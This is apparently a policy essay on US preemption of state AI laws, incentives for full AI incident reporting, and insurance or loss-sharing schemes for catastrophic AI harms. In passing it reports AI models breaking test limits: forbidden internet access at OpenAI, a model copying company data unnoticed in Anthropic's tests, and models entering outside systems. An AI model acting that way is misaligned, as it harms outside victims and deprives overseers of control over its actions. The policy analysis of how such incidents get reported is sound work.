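The federal government has tried several times to override, or preempt, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. The White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. That July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the executive measures is a statute. The three state laws therefore remain in effect.

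White House pressure has stopped at least one state disclosure bill. The Utah bill, which used the same computing and revenue thresholds as California, would have required developers to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the Senate after the administration called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

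The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A draft they published in June would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A letter opposing a freeze of that length was signed by 203 state lawmakers.

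On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would turn the clause into "floor preemption", meaning the federal act would override state laws that protect people less than it does but leave stronger ones in place. The full text isn't out. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, by 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities probably help the floor version, but they are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. The bill will also have to start again when the new Congress meets in January.

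The case for a single national rule rests mostly on cost and consistency. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argued at a December 1 debate that differing definitions create uncertainty and hurt small businesses most. CCIA estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Lehane's 2025 letter makes the better argument that federal bodies can handle sensitive national-security information and run tests that a state cannot. A single national office would also receive every report, and might notice the same failure at two companies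 that would otherwise have reported to different states.

Supporters of state action reply that the states have acted while Congress has not. Fiefia said in the same debate that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wanted Congress to identify the strongest state protections and match them nationally.

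On incident reporting, both sides overstate how much the states differ. A developer with one qualifying incident would have to notify four state offices under two main deadlines, but it would use the same definition each time. This is a nuisance but hardly a serious burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. The shared definition also weakens the argument that states are experimenting. New York had a different one and gave it up to match California's. All three states now probably miss the same break-ins, and a federal law that copied their list would miss them too. A state could still add such incidents to its own law under floor preemption, but probably not under the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

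## What makes companies report fully?

A law can require a company to report incidents, but the company still decides how hard to look for them and how much to write. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with bad reactions to vaccines. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes a case in which an American regulator was unclear about which documents on safety defects it wanted from carmakers. The manufacturers denied that there were defects, or that the defects affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for exactly the problem the regulator had raised.

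Precise rules can also fail. Some states exempted encrypted data from their laws on reporting data breaches, and companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. A frontier developer could similarly use the narrow definitions in the state AI laws to avoid reporting incidents. How fully it reports will depend a good deal on how much reporting harms or benefits it.

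### What a full report costs

Suppose a model gets into an outsider's system during a test, and its developer is deciding whether to send a full account to a reporting body. The invented figures below show how the usual protections work.

| Expected cost of reporting | $ million | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 0.2 | Nothing, though a simple form helps |
| Customers and rivals find out | 0.8 | Confidentiality, or removal of names |
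| A 10 percent chance of a $5 million fine | 0.5 | Limited immunity, or a receiver that cannot punish |
| A 5 percent chance that the report adds $40 million to a court award | 2.0 | A rule that keeps the report out of court |

The report costs the developer $3.5 million without protections and $0.2 million with all three. If the reporting body sends back advice worth $0.5 million, the developer will report only if it has all three protections. If only immunity were missing, the report would cost $0.7 million, more than the advice is worth. If the body never sends back anything useful, even a fully protected report isn't worth the $0.2 million.

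Confidentiality requires companies to trust the body, because it knows who reported and could accidentally reveal it. Removing names is safer, since nobody can leak or subpoena a name that the body has deleted. But it makes reports hard to check, and it works poorly in such a small industry, where a description of the model or the test may let a rival guess the company.

Immunity also works only if the reporter believes the promise. A body that receives reports but has no power to punish doesn't need to promise immunity, as long as it keeps names from those who can punish. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes prefer not to hear about incidents that might reflect badly on them, a problem that a separate body is less likely to have.

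Companies risk less by reporting near misses, because there is no victim to sue and less reason to fine anyone, although a later victim's lawyer could still use the report against the company. Near misses are also far more common than incidents that cause harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm.

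Fear of lawsuits seems to matter a great deal. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be likelier to report incidents if the reports had protection from legal discovery, the process by which the parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. (That is what they said they would do, which may differ from what they would actually do.)

### How aviation got people to report

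In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop near Washington, killing everyone on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has run since 1976.

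The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the reporting system but asked NASA to run it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA explaining that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the terms. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a stamped receipt. The FAA may still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

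- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing the names. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a study of reporting systems for AI by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, says the aviation system shields reporters from civil liability, but under its terms the FAA waives only its own penalties.

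The FAA will not use a report against the person who sent it, but it can still act on the violation if it learns of it from another source. The pilot can then show the receipt for the report and avoid the penalty, so reporting is worth most to pilots who think the FAA may find out anyway. An AI developer that expects its incident to go undetected would gain much less from immunity, so immunity works best alongside real enforcement.

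NASA says it generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and it has received over 2.3 million in total. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, to organisations that could fix a hazard. It also publishes extracts from reports in a monthly newsletter, so people who file reports can see that somebody reads them. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents this has prevented. It also cautions users of its database that voluntary reports are not a random sample, so the number of reports does not measure how often incidents happen.

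Applying this to AI companies is difficult because the reports come from individuals, not businesses, as NASA explained in a filing. A pilot can protect a licence by reporting, while the airline bears most of the legal risk. The nearest equivalent would be a channel for a developer's staff to report warning signs to a neutral body, such as the forbidden internet access that some people at OpenAI noticed in May 2026. Employees who used it would need protection from the company too, since it might be able to identify them if only a few people knew about the problem.

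The FAA forgoes fines when a company detects its own violation, promptly discloses it to the agency and acts to stop it happening again, according to an FAA circular. This gives companies a reason to search their own records, but they give up anonymity and report directly to the authority that could punish them. The policy covers only the FAA's penalties, so a company whose violation hurt someone could still face a lawsuit.

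The EU combines mandatory and voluntary reporting in aviation. Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, engineers, controllers and certain others must report listed kinds of events within 72 hours, and their employers then have another 72 hours to tell the authorities. People can report anything else voluntarily. Governments may not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation that they learned of only through a report, and employers may not punish the reporter. These protections don't cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. A person who is unsure whether an event is on the list can report it anyway and get the same protection. The American AI laws give a developer who is unsure whether an incident must be reported little reason to report it.

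### Why protection is not enough

A trusted receiver does not guarantee participation. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on ASRS. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and that some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because developers compete intensely and already share little about their models. Labour unions helped run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions.

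Hospitals have been more willing to share safety reports. A 2005 federal law lets them send reports to patient safety organizations, which analyse them and return advice. With narrow exceptions, plaintiffs cannot obtain these reports. In 2019, about a decade after the programme began, the health department's inspector general found that 59 percent of general acute-care hospitals worked with such an organization. Of those, 80 percent said the feedback had helped prevent harm to patients. Hospitals that stayed out often thought the programme duplicated their other safety work. The praise from hospitals that joined is weaker evidence than it looks, since those that expected little benefit had less reason to join. Still, useful advice was a large part of the programme's appeal.

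Members may not report if they can get the advice without doing so, as has happened in cybersecurity. In 2003 the economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed that sharing security information could lower every company's costs, but that each would free ride unless it had a further incentive to share. The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme, which distributes technical signs of attacks, later had this problem. Although the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gave contributors legal protection, the news site Nextgov reported in 2018 that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing, while well over a hundred were receiving information.

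A sharing body can also depend too heavily on one member's contributions. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the programme fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing.

One remedy is to give members something that others cannot get. Gailmard and colleagues suggest aggregated industry data, technical support and comparisons with other companies. A stricter body could cut off members that don't contribute, but this could punish an honest member that had no incidents, while a dishonest one could send trivial reports to keep its access. A better rule would require each member to search its records regularly and tell the others how many test runs it reviewed, how it reviewed them and what it found, even if it found nothing. Anthropic did roughly this in public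 in July 2026.

### Do confidential reports shield companies from their victims?

The main objection to protected reporting is that it can help a company hide what it did. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. They also cite a study which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent on average, possibly because companies took more care. A system that kept all such reports from the attorneys general might lose this benefit of accountability.

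Defenders of confidential reporting reply that learning and accountability need separate channels. A company won't volunteer an honest account to an agency that may fine it for what it writes, so Wei and Heim think it may take more than one system to pursue both aims. Defenders also argue that the law can protect the report without protecting the facts in it. Under the American patient safety law, for example, a plaintiff cannot obtain the hospital's report to a patient safety organization but can still get the patient's medical records and question the staff.

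If an AI model copied several hundred rows of a company's data during a test and the company didn't notice, much as happened in Anthropic's tests, a confidential report would let other developers close the same hole in their own test environments. But if that were the only report, the company would never hear about the copying. Leaving the facts unprotected would not help the company, because nobody looks for evidence of a break-in they don't know about. The developer needs a separate duty to notify the victim, like the one OpenAI proposed in September 2026.

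Aviation's reporting system, ASRS, would probably not have kept a report of this break-in confidential. It passes on reports of crimes and accidents with names attached, and unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime. An AI incident reporting system with similar rules would protect reports of earlier warning signs that were not yet known to have harmed anyone.

The conflict returns if the victim later sues and wants to prove that the developer knew of the danger. The victim could not use the earlier report, but could still pursue the claim by demanding the logs, security alerts and internal messages, and by questioning the engineers. That would be slower and more expensive than reading a finished analysis. The protection would also only partly reassure the developer. In the example above, it would remove only some of the $2 million in expected legal costs, because the logs might prove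 the same thing as the report. Any rule that removed the whole cost would have to take evidence away from victims.

Full reporting also depends on companies keeping records. Wei and Heim cite research finding that companies which fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, so a protected reporting channel needs to come with a duty to preserve logs. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short if an attacker compromises an AI agent gradually. They propose that reports cover the agent's memory, its permissions and the tools it used, but warn that such reports can leak sensitive data and that attackers may target the reporting system.

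Companies might also try to use the protection to withhold ordinary records. Florida's supreme court ruled in 2017 that hospitals could not use the federal patient safety law to withhold incident records that state law required them to keep. An AI law would need a similar limit, so that a developer could not hide a document from a court just by attaching it to a confidential report.

### What should an AI reporting system look like?

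Companies have contributed little to the AI Incident Database. Its founder, McGregor (2026), argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this is because developers' engineers and lawyers often have conflicting needs. Engineers need a detailed, candid record of what went wrong and why, but lawyers know that such a record could help a plaintiff establish harm. The lawyers had new reason to worry in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Many companies therefore collect complaints, bug reports and model flaws without calling them incidents.

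McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This could make a company's products safer, but the lesson would stay inside the company. For example, a requirement to block a certain network connection need not mention that a model once used it to attack someone, and a rival would not see the requirement or the reason for it.

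McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because officials already know how to collect reports of them and companies object less. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and set up a path to federal reporting. The definitions would matter a great deal, because specialists often use "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attackers. That meaning would leave out a model's attack on somebody else, even though the victim would call it a security incident.

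Researchers disagree about how much reporting should be mandatory. Bommasani and colleagues would begin with a tightly defined set of harms, requiring developers to report them and letting users report voluntarily. Gailmard and colleagues also favour a narrow start, because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones, and would protect companies that report promptly unless they were wilfully negligent. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University would make companies report every incident and near miss.

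Experience with self-driving cars supports requiring companies to report whenever a clearly defined event occurs. California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days and their cars' mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those collision reports with entries in the AI Incident Database, which come mostly from the press. Between 2019 and early 2025, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month. The two sources led to the same judgment about whether the problem was growing or under control little more often than chance would predict.

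A collision is much easier to recognise than the "materially increased catastrophic risk" in the state AI laws. A narrow mandate for AI could therefore cover minor events if they were as easy to recognise as a collision, such as a model entering an outside system without permission. Incident counts could be divided by the number of test runs, as collision counts are by miles driven, so that a developer that tests more does not look more dangerous merely because it reports more incidents.

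A protected voluntary channel, like the one in European aviation, would suit near misses. Sidhu and colleagues say no such system was in wide use for AI by July 2026. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38 percent of incidents. A good system would therefore also make it easy for victims, testers and staff to report.

The lessons then have to reach other developers. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues suggested letting agencies share anonymised findings with the industry when others could benefit. SB 53 still guarantees other developers only the annual summary.

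## How could competing developers share a catastrophic loss?

Better reporting can prevent accidents, but it doesn't pay for the ones that still happen. As of the end of 2026, each developer has to cover its own losses with insurance and whatever money it has.

### What a developer can do alone

Developers can buy very little insurance compared with what they might owe. Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the highest limits on specialised AI policies at $25 million to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that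 the biggest developers could afford billions of dollars of cover and would buy it, but that nobody sells it.

In October 2025 OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times. The company was considering insuring itself with some of the roughly $60 billion it had from investors, and Anthropic was already using its own money towards a $1.5 billion settlement. Self-insurance of this kind is a form of saving, so it can't fully cover a loss bigger than the amount saved.

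Existing policies may also not cover the accidents that matter most here. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the London law firm Stewarts, explains that a developer's own cyber policy won't automatically cover an attack that its AI agent launches on somebody else. A policy for professional errors generally requires a wrongful act by the company, which the victim would have to prove. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* adds that some AI policies cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain. A frontier model that escaped from a test would probably not be covered by either kind of policy.

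Insurance could discourage disclosure inside a company. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes deny executives liability cover because of a safety issue that staff had reported internally under the White House accord. Sacks thought this would help enforce the accord, but it would also give executives a reason to want such issues kept out of writing.

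Insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. CSIS cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file, and so far they have made limited use of them. The exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI, but a business whose insurer won't pay for damage caused by an AI model has more reason to sue the model's developer.

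National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a new AI insurance policy that the insurer Cowbell plans to sell from January 2027. It is for small and medium-sized businesses, so it will not help a frontier developer.

Insurers hesitate partly because AI losses could all arrive together. They rely on most of their customers not needing money at the same time, but a flaw in a widely used model could damage thousands of businesses in a day. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that more than 80 percent of deployments depend on just three model providers. aicentral, in *The coverage gap*, cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. They can't put a price on thousands of simultaneous claims. (Actual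 claims are still modest. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), on a study by the insurer Allianz, reports that AI would not yet rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers.)

In the documents for its share offering, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also said it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to National Law Review. Companies selling shares list almost every risk they can think of, so the warning alone is weak evidence, but the limits on policies now on sale support it.

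A developer could also try to transfer some of its risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. The investors put up all the money in advance and earn high interest, but they lose some or all of that money if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues estimate that such bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover. They think AI bonds would probably need costly risk assessments, because developers know much more about the danger than investors do.

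### How nuclear operators share a loss

In the 1950s, many people believed that nobody would build commercial nuclear reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which caps the industry's liability and now requires reactor owners to pool their money to pay claims up to the cap. That money comes mainly from retrospective premiums, which members of a pool owe only after one of them causes a large loss.

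The table shows who pays after an accident at a large reactor. The amounts come from the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, equally per reactor | $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion |
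| Surcharge | The same owners | 5 percent of the premiums, or about $0.75 billion |
| Anything more | Nobody, unless Congress approves a payment | Not fixed |

The first three layers add up to about $16.3 billion, a cap that changes with the number of reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counted 94 licensed reactors in August 2026. If all 94 are in the pool, the cap is now about $16.1 billion.

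Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage. The plant's insurer pays the first $500 million, and reactor owners divide the other $4.5 billion equally, at about $47 million per reactor. The federal regulations in eCFR (2026) limit the charge to $24.7 million per reactor in any calendar year, so the victims would wait into a second year for the last of their money, or into a seventh if the accident used up the whole pool.

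The company that caused the accident pays the same premium per reactor as everyone else. It loses its reactor, but it does not have to sell everything it owns to compensate the public.

The regulations also deal with owners that can't or won't pay. Every year, each owner must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, evidence that it could pay its premium, such as a letter of credit or accounts showing that it could find the cash within three months. If an owner doesn't pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a legal claim on all its property. An owner that could afford to repay the NRC but doesn't do so within 120 days faces a 30-day suspension of its licence, and may then lose the licence.

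Nobody has ever paid a retrospective premium, because no American nuclear accident has cost more than the first layer covers. The largest set of claims followed the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, for which insurers paid about $71 million in today's money. The nuclear scheme shows that competitors can agree to share losses and remain in the arrangement for decades, but it is still unknown whether they would pay promptly after a catastrophe.

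### What the operators got in return

In exchange for a cap on their liability, reactor owners accept all the liability for harm to the public, give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, and agree to pay for each other's accidents. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits the cap with helping to encourage private investment in nuclear power, and the industry still considers it essential for building new reactors.

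A company must belong to the pool to hold a licence to run a large reactor. One purpose of the law was to ensure there was money for victims, and if the pool had been voluntary, the neighbours of a non-member would have had only what that company could pay. A voluntary pool would probably also have lost its safest members to adverse selection, because the premium is the same for every large reactor.

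The American government would have less leverage over AI developers than over nuclear operators. It doesn't require a licence to train a frontier model, so it has no licence to suspend. A cap on liability would also be a weaker incentive, because developers have already built a very large industry without one, whereas many people thought that commercial nuclear power could not start without a cap. Developers could find a cap more attractive after the first enormous court award, but by then it would be too late to help with that loss.

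### Making rivals pay what one developer cannot

Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, the responsible developer would pay far more than a nuclear operator does, because its rivals would normally cover only what it could not pay. Any insurance it had would be used first, reducing the amount its rivals owed.

The American state funds that inspired the idea are called guaranty associations, and most insurers have to belong to one. After paying a failed member's customers, up to a limit, the association usually bills the surviving insurers in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state. (Many states then let those insurers recover some of the money through lower taxes or higher prices, so the public ends up paying part of it.)

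Friedman models each company's share on the fees charged by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which protects depositors when a bank fails. The FDIC charges riskier banks more, using formulas that combine financial and risk measures. Friedman suggests estimating a developer's riskiness from the computing power it uses, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI products. Unlike banks, which pay the FDIC in advance, AI developers would pay only after a catastrophe.

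Suppose a developer causes $60 billion of harm and can pay only $20 billion. Four other developers owe the remaining $40 billion, and a formula that weights revenue and computing power equally sets their shares at 35, 25, 20 and 20 percent. The table uses invented figures to show what each would owe under that formula, under revenue alone, and under computing power alone.

| Developer | Share of revenue | Share of computing power | Owes under the combined formula | Owes by revenue alone | Owes by computing power alone |
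|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | $14 billion | $20 billion | $8 billion |
| B | 25% | 25% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| C | 15% | 25% | $8 billion | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| D | 10% | 30% | $8 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion |

Now suppose A, the largest contributor, is outside the scheme. The other three must cover the same $40 billion, so B owes about $15.4 billion and C and D about $12.3 billion each. Their bills rise by more than half, and A saves $14 billion. If B also left, C and D would owe $20 billion each. The scheme could instead fix each member's share in advance so that nobody paid for an absent rival, but then the victims would not receive A's $14 billion.

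Friedman proposes a statute that would cover all frontier developers, rather than a contract that each could decline, because the absence of even one large developer matters so much. Every developer would still have a reason to lobby for a definition of "frontier developer" that excluded it.

### Fixing the shares

Developers would also fight over the formula. In the example, D would owe $4 billion or $12 billion depending on which measure the law used, so D would presumably argue that revenue was the fairest measure, while A would argue for computing power.

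None of Friedman's three measures shows how careful a company is. A developer that used a lot of computing power to test its models could owe more than one that skipped the tests. The measures are also hard to apply. Many companies keep their parameter counts secret, and Google would have to decide how much of its search revenue came from AI. Nobody can yet check which features of an AI developer predict a catastrophe, whereas the FDIC can check its formulas against many past bank failures.

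Equal shares, as in the nuclear scheme, would avoid the need to measure risk. They work fairly well for reactors because most of those covered are large and broadly similar, and a company with ten reactors pays ten times as much as a company with one. Congress has still had to let several small reactors on one site count as a single reactor, so a plant with six 120-megawatt units would pay at most $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. Reactors below 100 megawatts are not in the pool. If an AI scheme charged a fixed amount for each frontier model, developers would argue about whether two versions of a model counted as one model or two.

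Arguments over how to divide a shared loss can last for years. Members of an international nuclear agreement contribute to a shared fund for accidents too costly for a country's own compensation system. A 2007 US law requires suppliers of nuclear equipment and services to pay the American contribution, under a formula that the Department of Energy has to write. In February 2025, the department was still working on the formula, and the industry was worried about how it would divide the cost.

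### When should the others start paying?

Friedman's default is to share the loss only after the responsible developer can no longer pay. This gives that developer the most to lose, but it could destroy a company that the public needs. Friedman gives the example of a developer close to a major safety breakthrough. If that developer failed, its staff and technology might go to a less careful company or a foreign competitor.

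The law could therefore require the other developers to start paying sooner. The trigger could be a fixed sum, a percentage of what the responsible developer can pay, or a decision by an official body. In the example, a fixed trigger of $15 billion would leave the responsible developer with $5 billion and raise the others' bill from $40 billion to $45 billion. A trigger at half of what it can pay would leave it with $10 billion and raise their bill to $50 billion, of which A would owe $17.5 billion. Rivals would resent paying to keep a competitor in business, so Friedman suggests treating the money as a loan that the responsible developer must repay over time.

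An exhaustion trigger is less simple than it sounds, because somebody has to decide when a company can pay no more. A developer with $20 billion in cash might be worth hundreds of billions on the stock market, and it could sell new shares to pay its victims, though probably at a very low price after a catastrophe. In a bankruptcy, the victims might have to share what was left with suppliers, such as companies that had rented the developer chips. Rivals would insist that the developer could pay more, and the victims would have to wait until the dispute was settled.

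Determining the amount of harm also takes time, and a court case about a new kind of accident could last for years. A scheme could make early payments and correct them later, but contributors would want to know who would refund them if the developer won on appeal.

### Capped liability and compulsory insurance

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, addresses the question of liability directly, using nuclear law as a model. The proposal covers events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have caused them. For harm from these events, the developer's liability would be strict, exclusive and limited:

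- Strict liability means that victims would not have to prove the developer was careless. The developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.
- Exclusive liability means that victims would have a claim only against the developer, and not against, say, a hospital that used the model. Insurers would then need to cover one company instead of everyone in the supply chain.
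- Limited liability means that the law would set a maximum. Trout wants it well above what developers could pay by themselves, and thinks that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would not make them any more careful.

Every developer would also have to carry insurance for this liability. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay something for that danger now. Requiring insurance by law would also stop the safest companies from leaving the pool.

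Exclusive liability would be hard to apply to models with downloadable weights. If someone downloaded a model, removed its safeguards and caused a disaster, the original developer would, on a strict reading, have to pay for changes it could not prevent. But if liability moved to whoever had modified the model, the victims might have to sue someone with no money.

Some scholars would raise what developers pay rather than limit it. Trout and colleagues note that the law professor Gabriel Weil favours larger punitive damages, so that a company whose accident could easily have become a catastrophe pays something for the disaster it risked. Trout replies that unlimited liability is partly a fiction, since a company cannot pay more than it has. That is true, but a cap set too low would excuse a rich developer from damages it could afford.

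The more immediate difficulty is that insurance on this scale doesn't exist. A $200 billion cap is 4,000 times Munich Re's $50 million limit. If Congress required that much insurance today, it would in effect ban frontier development unless developers or the government supplied most of the cover.

### A mutual for frontier developers

Trout and colleagues propose that developers supply some of the money to cover a catastrophic loss through a non-profit mutual. Conventional insurers would contribute expertise and some of the money, but not most of it. The proposal's many contributors include staff of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, but only the lead author necessarily endorses all of it.

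The main precedent cited for sharing losses among developers is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by nuclear utilities, which requires its members to join an industry body that inspects their plants. NEIL is a good example of competitors insuring each other, but it is not a precedent for paying outside victims because, according to Trout, a different insurer has a monopoly on nuclear operators' liability to the public.

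A mutual usually collects money before anything goes wrong. If the five developers in the example each paid $1 billion a year, they would need eight years without a claim to collect $40 billion, ignoring investment income. Few people in AI would count on having that long. Retrospective premiums require almost no money in advance, but they depend on members being able to pay when the disaster happens. A mutual could combine the two by keeping a modest fund for early claims and reserving the right to bill its members for the rest.

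Friedman expects that developers facing shared residual liability might set up such mutuals voluntarily, because each would want to insure itself against a rival's catastrophe. Many of the largest American law firms, which also compete fiercely, own mutuals that cover claims against them. Friedman suggests offering basic cover to developers that meet minimum safety standards and more cover to those that do more. (Whether sharing losses makes companies more careful or less is a separate question.)

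### Losses that hit everyone at once

A loss-sharing pool works best when one member is in trouble and the others are not. AI developers use similar methods and often the same suppliers, so they could easily get into trouble at the same time. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had incidents in tests run by the same outside company, Irregular.

Suppose a shared flaw makes A cause a $60 billion disaster at the same time as the first developer, and A can also pay only $20 billion. B, C and D must then cover $80 billion between them. B owes about $30.8 billion instead of $10 billion, and C and D owe about $24.6 billion each instead of $8 billion. A law could excuse members from paying for a second catastrophe in the same year, but its victims would then receive much less than the victims of the first.

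A disaster at one company would weaken the others. Customers might stop using AI for a while, and governments might order every developer to suspend its models. Trout and colleagues worry that a catastrophic failure could set off a stock market crash, since AI companies account for so much of the market's recent growth. The contributors would then be trying to raise billions of dollars just as investors were pulling their money out of AI.

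### Could the members pay?

The richest developers could pay the amounts in the first example. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's cash and similar assets at $131 billion before its share sale, so a $14 billion bill would take a little over a tenth of them. But it also estimates that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power (other coverage puts the minimum at $417 billion). A company that needs its cash for those contracts might struggle to quickly pay even a bill it can afford.

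If one contributor can't pay, either the others must pay more or the victims receive less. Suppose D can pay only $5 billion of its $8 billion. Dividing the missing $3 billion among the others in proportion to their existing shares would add about $1.3 billion to A's bill, $0.9 billion to B's and $0.8 billion to C's. That protects the victims, but then no member can know the most it might owe.

Paying in instalments would help. If an AI scheme used the same yearly proportion as the nuclear rules, A would pay about $2.2 billion a year and the four contributors together about $6.3 billion. Victims would get the last of the $40 billion in the seventh year, so somebody would have to lend the money for them to rebuild their homes and businesses sooner.

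The nuclear rules for checking on owners and replacing missed payments could apply fairly directly to American developers, but they would be much weaker against a foreign company with few American assets.

### Who bears the loss above a cap?

Members would want a limit on what they could owe, but someone else would have to bear any loss above it. If the law in the first example capped each contribution at $10 billion, A would pay $10 billion instead of $14 billion and the others' bills would stay the same, so the victims would receive $56 billion of the $60 billion. If A's missing $4 billion were added to the others' bills instead, C and D could each pay only another $2 billion before reaching the cap, which would be just enough. A slightly larger disaster would leave some losses unpaid even after every member had paid its maximum.

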